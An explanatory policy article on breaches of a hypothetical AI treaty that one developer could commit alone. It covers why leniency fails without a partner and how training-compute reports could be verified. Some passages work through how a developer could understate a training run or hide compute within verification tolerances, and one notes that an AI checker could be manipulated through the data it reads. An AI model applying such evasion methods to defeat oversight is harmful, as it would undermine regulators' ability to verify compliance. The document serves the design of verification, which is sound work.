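# AI treaty breaches a single developer could commit without outside collaborators

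## What can one developer do alone that a treaty would forbid?

An international agreement on AI development would commit its member states to limits on how anyone within their borders builds and uses the most capable AI systems. For example, it might cap the computation used to build a new system or bar companies from using a system that has failed a safety test. No such agreement is in force as of December 2026. The United States and China have so far only set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, neither of which limits what a company may build. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the official statements from September 2026. As of mid-November, the next talks had not yet taken place and the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are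 Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Researchers have worked out in some detail what states might agree on and how they could check compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses three goals as illustrations: knowing where the world's AI chips are, ensuring that known chips are not being used to build a system above an agreed size, and ensuring that safety tests examine the real system and not a stand-in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written largely at the American policy institute RAND, has a longer list of possible rules, including regular tests for dangerous abilities, a halt to further work on a system whose risks nobody can manage, and limits on military systems.

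The parties to a treaty are states, so a company cannot breach it directly in the legal sense. A government signs the treaty, then passes laws or sets licence conditions that bind the companies on its territory. A government agency or a third party must then check whether everyone complies. Nuclear arms control has used both. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects on behalf of many states, and the United States and the Soviet Union checked on each other.

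### Training, fine-tuning and compute

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A developer, meaning a company or institute that trains advanced models, starts with useless weights and adjusts them step by step using enormous amounts of data. This process is called training, and for a leading model it takes thousands of specialised chips several months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually with far less computation, to give it a skill or change its behaviour. Running a model, also called inference, uses the finished weights without changing them.

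All three need compute (computing power), which researchers count in chips or in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Most proposals start from compute because, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains, data and algorithms are easy to copy, while chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones. But counting chips does not show what they are used for. Most chips that run AI models can also train them, as the *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's work points out. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the building of very powerful AI. If a company says it is only serving customers, inspectors usually cannot tell from the hardware alone whether that is true.

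Verification schemes therefore begin with a declaration, the developer's official account of its chips and their use. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, organisations with large amounts of compute would declare which chip clusters they own and how they used them, including the weights, training data and code. They would disclose this material through technology that lets a verifier run agreed tests on it without being able to take it away.

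### Four breaches

A developer could break an AI agreement alone in several ways. It could misreport training by giving a false account of how it made a model, such as declaring a four-month run as two months to keep the total under the permitted limit. In prohibited fine-tuning, a small team could take an approved model and spend a week training it on pathogen genetic sequences that the agreement puts off limits. Banned internal deployment requires no new training. A company could keep a model from the public after it fails safety tests but let its own engineers continue using it to write code. Hidden capability research involves experiments and ideas meant to make AI systems more able. If states had restricted costly experiments on better training methods, a developer could run a few hundred of them and record the work as routine product testing.

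A developer could do any of these things without leaving a trace in a product that outsiders can buy. Developers already do a lot of work out of public view, and a forbidden project would look much like many of the permitted ones. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of it went to serving customers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was divided about evenly between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of models it released.

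### Who else has to know?

A single-developer breach is a violation that needs no knowing help from any person or firm outside the developer. One can identify such a breach by listing everyone whose help it requires, including the chip seller, the cloud host (the firm that owns and runs rented chips), the power supplier, any contractors and the developer's own staff, then crossing out the staff and anyone who can do their part without knowing what it is for. If anyone remains, the breach has an outside accomplice, and the authorities could try leniency, the reduced punishment that competition regulators offer to the first member of a cartel to confess. Otherwise, there is no second firm to receive the offer.

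A company that owns its data centre could carry out the week of forbidden fine-tuning without outside collaborators. The seller delivered the chips a year ago for lawful purposes, and the power company supplies electricity regardless of what happens in the building. The weights, the data and the people who know how to combine them are already on site. The company could also commit the other three breaches alone, as long as it used only the chips it already has.

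Most breaches on rented chips still count as the work of one developer, because the host can supply the machines without learning what they are used for. Cloud customers already use a hardware feature called Confidential Computing to run jobs that the host cannot read. The host is still a possible witness, since it sees how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which can be revealing. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that its cloud suppliers, who are also its competitors, may "gain insight" into its business and its compute needs (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

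Law could change that. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the compute provider confirms the notification before granting access. A developer that wanted to hide a large run on rented compute would then have to deceive the provider or secure its cooperation, which would involve a second firm that could reveal the breach. The scheme would initially cover only large training runs, so it would do little about fine-tuning or internal use.

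How much this matters depends on who owns the chips. The Epoch AI estimates below show each developer's compute at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median estimate) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Its parent, Google |
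| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | Its parent, SpaceX; some sites have joint owners |

This group no longer includes a large stand-alone AI company with its own chips. xAI was the only one, according to Epoch AI, and SpaceX has since bought it. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it makes sense to treat the whole corporation as the developer, since the people who run the data centres and the people who train the models have the same employer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI groups the chips of Chinese companies together, so its figures do not show which Chinese developers own their chips.

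Anthropic is moving part of the way towards owning its computing capacity. In September 2026 it began signing purchase commitments and leases for Anthropic Direct, a programme meant to make it less dependent on the big cloud companies. According to Forlini, outside partners will still secure the sites and power and manage the data centres. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so a single company can develop AI on its own chips and also see what two rivals do with the capacity they rent from it.

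### When the government knows

A developer that cheats may be deceiving its own government along with everyone else. That is the easier case for a verifier, because the government has police powers over the company. It also has a reason to use them, since the company's breach puts the state in breach of the treaty. MIRI adds that domestic companies tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break laws, so some tools designed for treaties would be excessive against them.

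The government may instead know about the breach and shield the company, perhaps because it wants the resulting model. The forbidden work may be the same, with the same staff and chips, but a clean report from the national inspectorate is no longer evidence of compliance, and an employee who complains to the national authorities is complaining to a party to the scheme. If officials also help falsify the company's declaration, the developer is no longer acting alone. Scher and Thiergart design for this harder situation, with well-resourced states as the opponents.

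From abroad, a violation by a company acting alone can look identical to one in which its government is complicit. Baker and colleagues suggest telling them apart by giving governments a duty to report violations. A host government should notice a violation on its territory sooner than an international verifier does, so if it reports the company, that suggests the company is to blame, and if it stays silent, it may be complicit. This works well for something as big as a months-long training run, but badly for a week of fine-tuning, which an honest government could easily miss.

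### Where the breaches fall in a verification scheme

The framework of Baker and colleagues splits the problem into four claims. If all four hold, it follows logically that the developer has made no large-scale forbidden use of compute:

- the declared work took place as declared;
- that work, truthfully described, obeys the rules;
- the known data centres did no large-scale work beyond the declared work;
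- there are no hidden data centres, or scattered collections of chips, big enough for a violation.

The four breaches fall mainly under the first three claims, which concern buildings the verifier already knows about. A developer that halves the reported length of a training run falsifies the first claim. A team that leaves its fine-tuning out of the records falsifies the third. Internal deployment and capability research falsify the first claim if the company disguises them as permitted work, and the third if it omits them. The second claim covers a bolder or more careless developer that declares the pathogen data openly and hopes nobody looks.

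A hidden data centre is a poor option for a company acting alone. It takes thousands of chips, a building and a large supply of electricity, so the company would have to involve sellers, builders and a utility, some of whom may well wonder what they are helping with. The company could instead move chips it already owns, but counting chips and installing cameras, the low-tech inspections that Scher and Thiergart say could begin at once, are meant to detect that. Using the chips where they already are is cheaper and involves fewer people.

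A sensible cheat would lie about whichever claim the verifier checks worst, so a verification scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues therefore want several independent ways of checking every claim, and they describe six layers. One uses security features inside the chips to log what they do. Two use equipment outside the chips, with one tapping the network between them and the other measuring physical quantities such as electric power. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. These three could start soonest, though nobody knows how well they would work. Developers will probably be able to circumvent the hardware layers until engineers solve a long list of open problems.

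The framework also has a lower limit. It covers only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months, and according to the framework, the threshold might have to be higher in practice. Even the lower figure leaves a large developer a lot of room, since 5,000 H100s would have been about 0.3 per cent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025. Training a leading model takes far more compute than the limit, and a short fine-tuning run takes far less. Internal deployment may fall on either side, depending on how many employees use the model and how heavily they use it. Research experiments may each be small but add up to a large total.

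Baker and colleagues concede that a model may not need large-scale use to be dangerous, but they give two reasons for the limit. A lower limit would mean intruding on small computing clusters and even consumer hardware, and it would require more precise measurement than most of the methods offer. The first reason matters little for a leading developer, whose data centres inspectors would already be visiting, but the second still applies fully. They judge that a small job could fall within the sensors' margin of error and need so few people that interviews and whistleblower programmes might miss it too. Only the chips' security features and the network taps might detect such a job, and neither is ready.

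## Why does leniency for firms fail here?

Competition regulators also have to find offences that happen in private and leave outsiders little to measure. A cartel is a secret agreement between firms that ought to compete, usually to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers. Since the 1990s, regulators have relied heavily on leniency to find cartels. They promise immunity to the first member to confess, so every member worries that another will confess first.

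A developer that breaks an AI agreement alone has no partner to worry about, and without one leniency loses most of its force.

### How leniency breaks up a cartel

Suppose two manufacturers have been fixing prices and one of them gets nervous. In the United States it would go to the Antitrust Division, the part of the Justice Department that enforces competition law. The Justice Department's *7-3.000*, the chapter of its manual on criminal antitrust cases, describes three steps:

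1. The company asks for a "marker", which holds its place in line. It has to admit that it has found signs of a criminal violation and name the industry. While it holds the marker, nobody else can get one for the same conspiracy.
2. It hands over evidence and receives a conditional letter of leniency.
3. It receives a final letter, normally after the Division has finished prosecuting the others.

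Only the first company to report a cartel can get leniency, and the terms are most generous if it comes forward before the Division has heard about the cartel. It must report promptly after discovering the offence, confess as a company, cooperate throughout and try to repay its victims. It must not have forced others to join or been the clear leader of the scheme. In return, neither the company nor its cooperating staff face criminal charges. A company can still qualify after an investigation has begun if the Division does not yet have enough evidence to convict it, but its staff then have no guarantee of protection.

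Leniency works against cartels because every member ends up holding evidence against the rest. The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo points out in *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust* that cartel members cannot sign a contract and ask a court to enforce it. They have to keep each other in line with the promise of future profits and the threat of a price war, so they watch one another for years and accumulate evidence as a by-product. If a single wrongdoer takes care to act unobserved, "nobody can betray him but his own mistakes".

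A company is not quite a single wrongdoer, because its employees can witness a breach. But it can keep them cooperating in ways a cartel can't, such as through salaries, promotions and managers who assign the work.

### A worked example

Suppose continuing the secret scheme is worth 6 to each of two firms, and the fine is 30. The authorities have a 10 per cent chance of discovering the scheme on their own. If both firms stay silent, each can expect 6 minus 10 per cent of 30, which is 3. A firm that reports first pays no fine but gives up the scheme, so it gets 0. If both report, each has an even chance of being first and loses 15 on average. A firm that stays silent while its partner reports loses 30, because the report ends the scheme before it earns anything more.

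| | Partner stays silent | Partner reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm stays silent** | 3 | −30 |
| **Firm reports** | 0 | −15 on average |

Let *p* be the chance that the partner reports. Silence is then worth 3(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 3 − 33*p*, and reporting is worth −15*p*. Silence is the better choice only if 3 − 33*p* > −15*p*, or *p* < 1/6. A firm that puts the chance of betrayal at one in five should therefore report to the Division immediately. Its partner can make the same calculation, which gives each firm more reason to suspect the other.

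*The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023), a US government note to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, explains leniency as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by confessing, whatever the other does. In the example here, by contrast, silence is the better choice for both firms if they trust each other completely, so the regulator has to damage that trust.

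The right-hand column of the table does not apply to a lone developer, which has no partner. With *p* at zero, the company compares 3 for silence with 0 for reporting, so it will not report even if offered full immunity. If *d* is the chance of detection, silence is worth 6 − 30*d*, which is better than reporting with full immunity until *d* exceeds 20 per cent. If the authorities waive only half the fine, reporting costs the company 15, and silence remains better until *d* exceeds 70 per cent.

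The difference is clearest when there is no chance of detection. A cartel member then does better by staying silent only while the chance of betrayal is below 2/7, or about 29 per cent. Two firms that suspect each other could therefore bring down a cartel that no inspector knew about, whereas a lone developer would never have a reason to confess. This fits Spagnolo's argument that leniency can deter cartels with much lower expected penalties than ordinary law enforcement needs, because it undermines trust between members and does not have to make the crime unprofitable.

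The numbers are only illustrative, and a forbidden AI model could be worth far more than 6. If it were worth 15, the lone developer would stay silent unless the chance of detection exceeded 50 per cent. If it were worth more than the fine of 30, the developer would stay silent whatever the chance of detection.

A cash reward would not easily fix this. In one of Spagnolo's models, the authorities use the other cartel members' fines to pay a bounty to the first firm that reports. If fines are high enough, this could deter cartels completely without any inspections. In the example, any bounty above 3 would make reporting the better choice even for a firm that trusted its partner, and the partner's fine of 30 would easily cover it. Spagnolo keeps the bounty below the total of the other members' fines so that a group cannot profit by taking turns reporting. When a developer acts alone, there is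 no other member to fine, so the public would have to pay the company for confessing to its own breach, and the company could break the rules to collect the reward.

### How well leniency works on cartels

The case for leniency rests mostly on how many firms have come forward. The United States had a leniency policy from 1978, but it left so much to officials' discretion that very few firms applied. In 1993 the Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first firm to report before an investigation. Applications then rose more than tenfold, according to Spagnolo, and they rose similarly in the European Union after it made its programme more predictable in 2002.

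Gaetano Lapenta's background note for the OECD, *The future of leniency programmes* (2023), collects later figures. One review of the European Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017 found that all but two of the investigations began with a firm seeking immunity. The share was lower in Spain, where 36 of 86 decisions between 2010 and 2022 were based on leniency applications.

None of this shows that leniency has made cartels rarer. Spagnolo, who believes it has, admits nobody knows. More convictions could mean that regulators are catching a larger share of cartels or that there are more cartels to catch, and a programme that deterred every cartel would produce no convictions. Lapenta also reports that leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. Lapenta doubts that they fell because leniency had left few cartels to report, since studies from the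 EU and the United States suggest that the share of undetected cartels is high and has hardly changed in decades.

One of Lapenta's possible explanations, which matters for any AI agreement, is that regulators may move staff away from their own investigations when leniency brings in plenty of cases. Firms then have less fear of detection, and fewer of them apply for leniency. The US government note similarly describes a growing fear of detection as the core of a successful programme. Leniency can use that fear to break up a cartel, but the regulator still has to create it.

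### Can a company conspire with itself?

The US leniency policy covers only criminal conspiracies under Sections 1 and 3(a) of the Sherman Act, the country's main competition statute. Section 3(a) applies the same rule as Section 1 to US territories and the District of Columbia. The Justice Department's *Leniency Policy* page describes the policy as tailored to price-fixing, bid-rigging and market allocation. All three require an agreement between separate parties.

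Large AI developers often consist of several legal entities. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and SpaceXAI to SpaceX. If the law treated a parent and its subsidiary as two parties, a regulator could in theory offer immunity to whichever confessed first. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled this out for Section 1 in the 1984 Copperweld case. Copperweld had bought Regal, a maker of steel tubing, and was accused of conspiring with it against a competitor. The Court held that a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary cannot conspire with each other under Section 1.

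The Court reasoned that officers of one company do not pursue separate economic interests, so an agreement among them does not combine power that was previously divided. The same is true of a company and its internal divisions. A wholly owned subsidiary differs from a division mainly in its paperwork, and the Court compared parent and subsidiary to a team of horses under a single driver. Regal's previous owner had run it as a division for four years before it became Copperweld's subsidiary, and the change made no meaningful difference to how it operated.

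The justices left open what happens when the parent owns only part of the other company. That could matter for jointly owned AI data centres, since a partner with its own shareholders may benefit from reporting a breach, but a corporation that owns everything it needs has no such partner.

The Court conceded that its reading leaves a "gap", because one firm with enough market power can restrain trade just as much as two firms acting together. It thought Congress had left the gap on purpose, since judging every decision of a single firm might discourage vigorous competition. An AI agreement has no such reason to treat single firms more lightly. A week of forbidden fine-tuning is equally dangerous whether one company or two carried it out, and the law that puts a treaty into effect could ban it in both cases. Governments could therefore punish a single-developer breach despite Copperweld, but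 the case shows why they could not just extend the existing leniency policy to cover one. The Court's economic reasoning also suggests that redefining the parties would achieve little, because a parent and a subsidiary that share all their profits and losses have no reason to race each other to report a breach.

### Companies that report themselves

One objection is that regulators often reward single firms for confessing. In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted one self-disclosure policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, and most of the offences it covers, such as fraud, need no second company. According to a summary by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), unless there are aggravating circumstances, the department will not prosecute a company that voluntarily reports misconduct the department did not know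 about, cooperates fully and puts things right. A company that narrowly misses these conditions gets 50 to 75 per cent off the low end of the normal range of fines. Others can get at most 50 per cent off.

Economic theory supports such offers. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that lower penalties for offenders who report themselves save the authorities money, because fewer offenders are left to find. Their model concerns individuals acting alone, so it doesn't depend on betrayal, but it does require that those who stay silent risk punishment. In the worked example, a 75 per cent discount would leave the lone developer paying 7.5, and it would report only if the chance of detection exceeded 45 per cent. That threshold is 70 per cent with the 50 per cent discount, as before, and only complete immunity lowers it to 20 per cent.

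Complete immunity might be hard to offer under an AI agreement. Under the US policy, a disclosure does not count as voluntary if the company already had a duty to make it. Verification schemes for AI start from declarations, so a developer that had left a training run out of its declaration would be confessing to something it should have reported months earlier. Governments could write a more forgiving rule, but they would have to decide what happens to the model. If the developer had to delete it, confessing would mean losing everything it had gained, but if it could keep the model, breaking the rules and confessing afterwards would become an easy way to get one.

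Self-disclosure looks more promising when the company's leaders did not order the breach. A research team might run forbidden experiments without permission, and an executive who discovered them would have good reasons to report the team, because the company gains little from the work and could lose its licence. A new owner who finds a breach in the developer's records could be in a similar position. But neither situation arises when the company's current leaders planned the breach, and those breaches are also the most likely to have the best chips and staff.

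### Setting colleagues against each other

Leniency can also apply to people, which is a better objection to the idea that it needs two firms. Since 1994, the Antitrust Division's Individual Leniency Policy has let an employee who took part in a cartel report it without the employer and escape prosecution. The employee must come forward before the Division knows about the cartel, tell the whole truth, and not have forced others to join or clearly have led it. *Requirements of the Individual Leniency Program*, a chapter in a handbook for lawyers, describes the friction this policy creates between a company and its guilty employees as intentional. Only one company or individual can get leniency for each conspiracy, so an employee who reports first may prevent the employer from getting immunity.

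Colleagues could race each other to report in the same way. Suppose ten engineers carry out the forbidden fine-tuning, and each faces the payoffs of the two firms in the table. If each engineer has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting, each faces about a one-in-six chance that at least one of the other nine will report. That is roughly the point at which staying silent stops being the better choice. Ten people who all seem quite loyal can therefore pose a greater risk to one another than two firms with long experience of keeping secrets. The calculation is weakest in assuming independence, since people who work closely together may all stay silent for the same reasons.

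The existing policy could not do this for an AI breach, because it covers participation in a Section 1 conspiracy, and by the logic of Copperweld, ten employees carrying out one company's plan have not formed one. Legislators would need a new scheme with penalties for individuals. If a treaty led only to fines for companies, employees would face no punishment and so have no reason to race for immunity. Antitrust law does have personal penalties, including up to ten years in prison, and the Justice Department considers them its most effective deterrent.

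The scheme would also have to account for employees who wait for their company to confess. In US cartel cases, a company that reports before any investigation protects all its cooperating staff as well as itself. Employees who expect their employer to confess if things go wrong can therefore wait for that protection instead of reporting the breach themselves. If a lone developer's leaders never intend to confess, its staff may not know that this protection won't come.

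Rewards can encourage reports from people whom immunity would not, including employees who did nothing wrong. In July 2025 the Justice Department, in partnership with the US Postal Service, announced rewards for reporting antitrust crimes. A whistleblower whose information leads to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can normally expect 15 to 30 per cent of it. The department announced the first reward on 29 January 2026, according to Jones Day's *Special Delivery* (2026), another law firm's briefing. It paid $1 million to someone who had exposed bid-rigging in online used-car auctions, which led to a fine of $3.28 million. According to Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Pays First Whistleblower Award Under Antitrust Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), an official spoke of a "frenzy" of new reports since the programme began. This is encouraging, but one payment and an official's description are weak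 evidence that the programme finds cartels that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

In a 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, the head of US criminal antitrust enforcement, Daniel Glad, said the rewards add a second race, "insider against company", to the one between firms. Glad expects this second race to matter most when firms collude through software, since the engineers, data scientists and product managers who built the tool may all know what it does. An AI developer's staff are in much the same position, at least when a forbidden project is large.

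King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026), by a former official who helped launch the programme, explains how this race differs from leniency. Several people can share a reward in one case, and an employee can still qualify after the Division has learned of the cartel, if the information is new. But an employee probably can't get a reward once the employer has a leniency marker, because the company's application obliges its staff to cooperate. The link to the postal service can be slight. In the used-car case, it was incidental use of the mail.

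Guilty employees need protection from prosecution as well as money. Crowell & Moring's *Antitrust Division Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program* notes that claiming a reward does not bring the protection that leniency does. King & Spalding's article suggests that an employee could receive both, or could negotiate a separate promise of non-prosecution. An engineer who ran part of a forbidden training job would want this protection settled before contacting anyone.

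Rewards do not depend on there being a cartel. In October 2026 the Justice Department (2026) created a programme for tips about fraud, which a single company can commit alone. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges in certain areas, such as health care and government benefits, and the person can still receive a larger reward later if the case ends in heavy penalties. Most US programmes pay only after a case is over. Early payment would suit AI breaches, because a verifier needs to hear about a forbidden model while it can still stop its use. But Law360's *Racing Against Whistleblowers Could Cost Companies* reports experts' concern that companies will rush their internal investigations to get to the government first, which could backfire.

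Rewarding insiders who report breaches could make leniency for the company worth offering again. In the worked example, the lone developer confesses under full immunity only if the chance of detection exceeds 20 per cent, and the authorities alone have a 10 per cent chance of detecting the breach. Confession would become the better choice if there were also an independent chance of more than one in nine that an employee would report it. If confessing only halved the company's fine, that chance would have to exceed two in three.

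## Can a developer's report of its own training run be checked?

A developer acting alone has little to fear from a false report unless somebody can check it. At present, governments mostly take the developer's word. The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models trained with more than about 10²⁵ FLOP as a possible systemic risk, and a US executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) point out in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that both relied on developers to report their own totals because nobody had a technical means of checking them.

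A developer could misreport its training by understating the compute, leaving out some of the data or a whole training stage, or describing a smaller model than the one it built.

### An understated run

The usual estimate of training compute is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

A model's parameters, or weights, are its adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

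Suppose a treaty caps training at 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer goes well over the cap by training a model of 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, but declares only 8 trillion. It uses 20,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| | True run | Declared run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | 200 billion |
| Training tokens | 20 trillion | 8 trillion |
| Compute | 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
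| Time on 20,000 chips | about 35 days | about 14 days |

The developer could reach the same false total by declaring all 20 trillion tokens but understating the model's size as 80 billion parameters. That lie would be riskier because anyone with access to the weights can count the parameters. The weights don't record how many tokens the model was trained on, and the model's abilities give only a rough idea of that number.

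### Accounting for the missing 21 days

The developer can change the number of tokens in its declaration, but its chips were still busy for 35 days. Compute accounting therefore checks that the declared work adds up to all the work the chips could have done. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative. To show that it has not trained a model above some limit, a developer provides evidence of every job its data centres ran, then shows that none contributed to such a model and that together they used the full capacity.

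In the example, the chips were active for 16.7 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour), which a verifier could establish with electricity meters on the servers. The declared run needs only 6.7 million. The developer must explain the remaining 10 million, either by producing records of other work or by claiming that its chips ran slowly.

The excuse about slow chips is hard to rule out. If each chip has a theoretical peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the true run used 40 per cent of that peak, while the declared run, stretched over 35 days, would have used 16 per cent. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent depending on the job, the hardware and the software, and that there is no simple way to deduce how much a chip is computing, even from physical measurements. Large training runs commonly reach about 50 per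 cent, so 16 per cent would look suspicious for a company's most expensive project, but it would not prove that the company had lied.

One proposed remedy is to assume that declared work ran efficiently and require the developer to account for any remaining chip time. This can penalise honest developers. Suppose the verifier assumes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, but an honest company with poorer software manages only 3 × 10¹⁴. Its run of 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 18.5 days, but the verifier credits it with only 14, so a quarter of its chip time appears to be missing.

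If the verifier tolerated a gap of that size, an efficient developer could declare exactly 10²⁵ FLOP and use 1.33 × 10²⁵, a third more than the cap allows. The allowance also accumulates. Over a year, a quarter of the time on these 20,000 chips comes to 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough to train the forbidden model twice.

Repeated calculations also make the total harder to check. Chips often recompute an intermediate result because that is quicker than fetching it from memory, and the formula above does not count the repeats. If the chips redo the whole prediction part of every step, they perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six. A developer whose hardware did 1.28 × 10²⁵ operations could then honestly report 9.6 × 10²⁴. A treaty would have to specify whether its cap includes the repeats, and a verifier that estimates operations from power use would have to know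 how much recomputation the chips did.

Compute accounting should therefore catch a developer that hides 60 per cent of a run, but it could easily miss one that hides 15 per cent. A developer could also account for the missing 21 days by declaring jobs it never ran, so the verifier needs a way to test whether declared jobs happened.

### Re-running a sample of the steps

Training consists of a very large number of similar steps. In each step, the program takes a batch of data, computes the gradient (how much and in which direction to change each weight to improve the model's predictions) and updates the weights. Someone who has the program, the batch and the weights from before a step can do a replay check, which means repeating the step and comparing the result with the recorded one.

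A verifier needs to repeat only a few steps. If a fraction *f* of the recorded steps are false and the verifier picks *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false step is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of steps are false and 300 are sampled at random, the chance of sampling at least one false step is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. The length of the run makes almost no difference to this chance. If each step in the example used 16 million tokens, the declared run would have 500,000 steps. Repeating 300 of them would take about 4,000 chip-hours, compared with 6.7 million for the whole run.

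Sampling works poorly when false steps are rare. By the same formula, if one in every thousand steps is false, catching one with the same confidence takes about 3,000 samples, and 300 samples would almost certainly miss a single false step among 500,000. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little compute and cover every step, such as checking that the weights never change abruptly.

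*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher et al., 2026) tested the formula on very small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Some of the runs it checked were fabrications that reused the statistics of genuine training. None of its statistical detectors could tell these from genuine runs, but rerunning randomly chosen segments of training exposed them at roughly the rate the formula predicts.

Checking a sample of training steps works only if the developer cannot change its records after learning which steps the verifier has picked. The standard solution is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. It is practically impossible to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The developer hands over hashes of its records as training proceeds, which commits it to the contents without revealing them, and the verifier picks the steps to check afterwards.

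#### From proof-of-learning to Training Witnesses

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021. The developer saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights during training, and a list of the data used between them. The verifier then re-runs some of the intervals.

Rounding makes the comparison difficult. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and AI chips do not always add in the same order. An honest repeat of the training produces weights close to the recorded ones but not identical, so the verifier has to allow a margin. Later researchers showed that a cheat could produce records that passed the check using less computation than honest training.

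In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud also required the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, and each checkpoint to show signs of having memorised the data it had just seen. Liu and Sharma write in *Training Witnesses* (2026) that the memorisation test is poor at detecting undeclared additions to the training data. A model can remember everything on the declared list and still have learned from other data.

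Liu and Sharma's own system, published in September 2026, logs every update. Each entry contains fingerprints of the data batch, of the weights before and after the update, and of the optimiser's state (the running figures the training program uses to decide the size of each change). Each entry also depends on the one before it, so if an old entry is altered, the next one no longer matches it.

Hashing all the weights at every step would be slow, so the system projects each block of weights onto a few fixed directions and hashes the much smaller set of numbers that results. Liu and Sharma prove that a change to the weights that leaves these numbers the same has to affect many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch in a replay. During training, the system replays a random sample of updates on the developer's own chips and adds the results to a certificate, which the verifier can check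 on a single ordinary processor core.

In tests on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, with 1 per cent of updates replayed, the system detected swapped, added and removed training data almost every time, at least in the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to plant hidden behaviour in a model. Training the 2-billion-parameter model, split across two chips, took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

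The same slowdown would add almost a week to the 35-day run. But the model in that example is 100 times larger and uses 10,000 times as many chips, and nobody has shown that the overhead stays the same at that scale.

The trust assumptions are a bigger problem for a treaty. Liu and Sharma let the cheating developer control the training program, data, memory and storage. But their system relies on a deliberately scrambled piece of software on the developer's machine to check everything else, and they assume that the developer cannot imitate it, modify it or extract its code. That assumption seems reasonable for the system's intended purpose, which is to let researchers trust one another's published results. It is much less safe against a large company with its own security engineers and a valuable model to protect. An inspectorate would probably want to run the software on hardware that it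 guards itself.

#### Missing data and missing stages

A complete record would help detect omitted data as well as omitted compute. Liu and Sharma's system lets a verifier who has the training data check whether a particular text was used or left out, which could support a ban on training with pathogen sequences. A developer might disguise such data, so Baker and colleagues suggest tracing samples to their source and having a trained AI model look for suspicious content. The developer will not want to show its data to outsiders. Scher and Thiergart propose having an AI system read the secret material and release only a harmless verdict. They thought this system might take one to four years to develop. It would also have to resist manipulation through the material it reads.

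Replay methods are hardest to apply to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. The model generates much of its own data during this stage, so nobody can fix a random order for that data in advance. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning now contributes a lot to the abilities of leading models, and a developer could leave it out of an otherwise accurate declaration.

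#### Allowing for honest differences

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) accounts for rounding by running the same honest training on different kinds of chip, recording how far the gradients differ and using the result to set a limit. A replay that exceeds the limit counts as a deviation. The method compares gradients because later operations in a step can shrink the traces of cheating before they reach the weights. In tests on language, vision and image-generating models, no attack succeeded, including one designed with knowledge of the limit.

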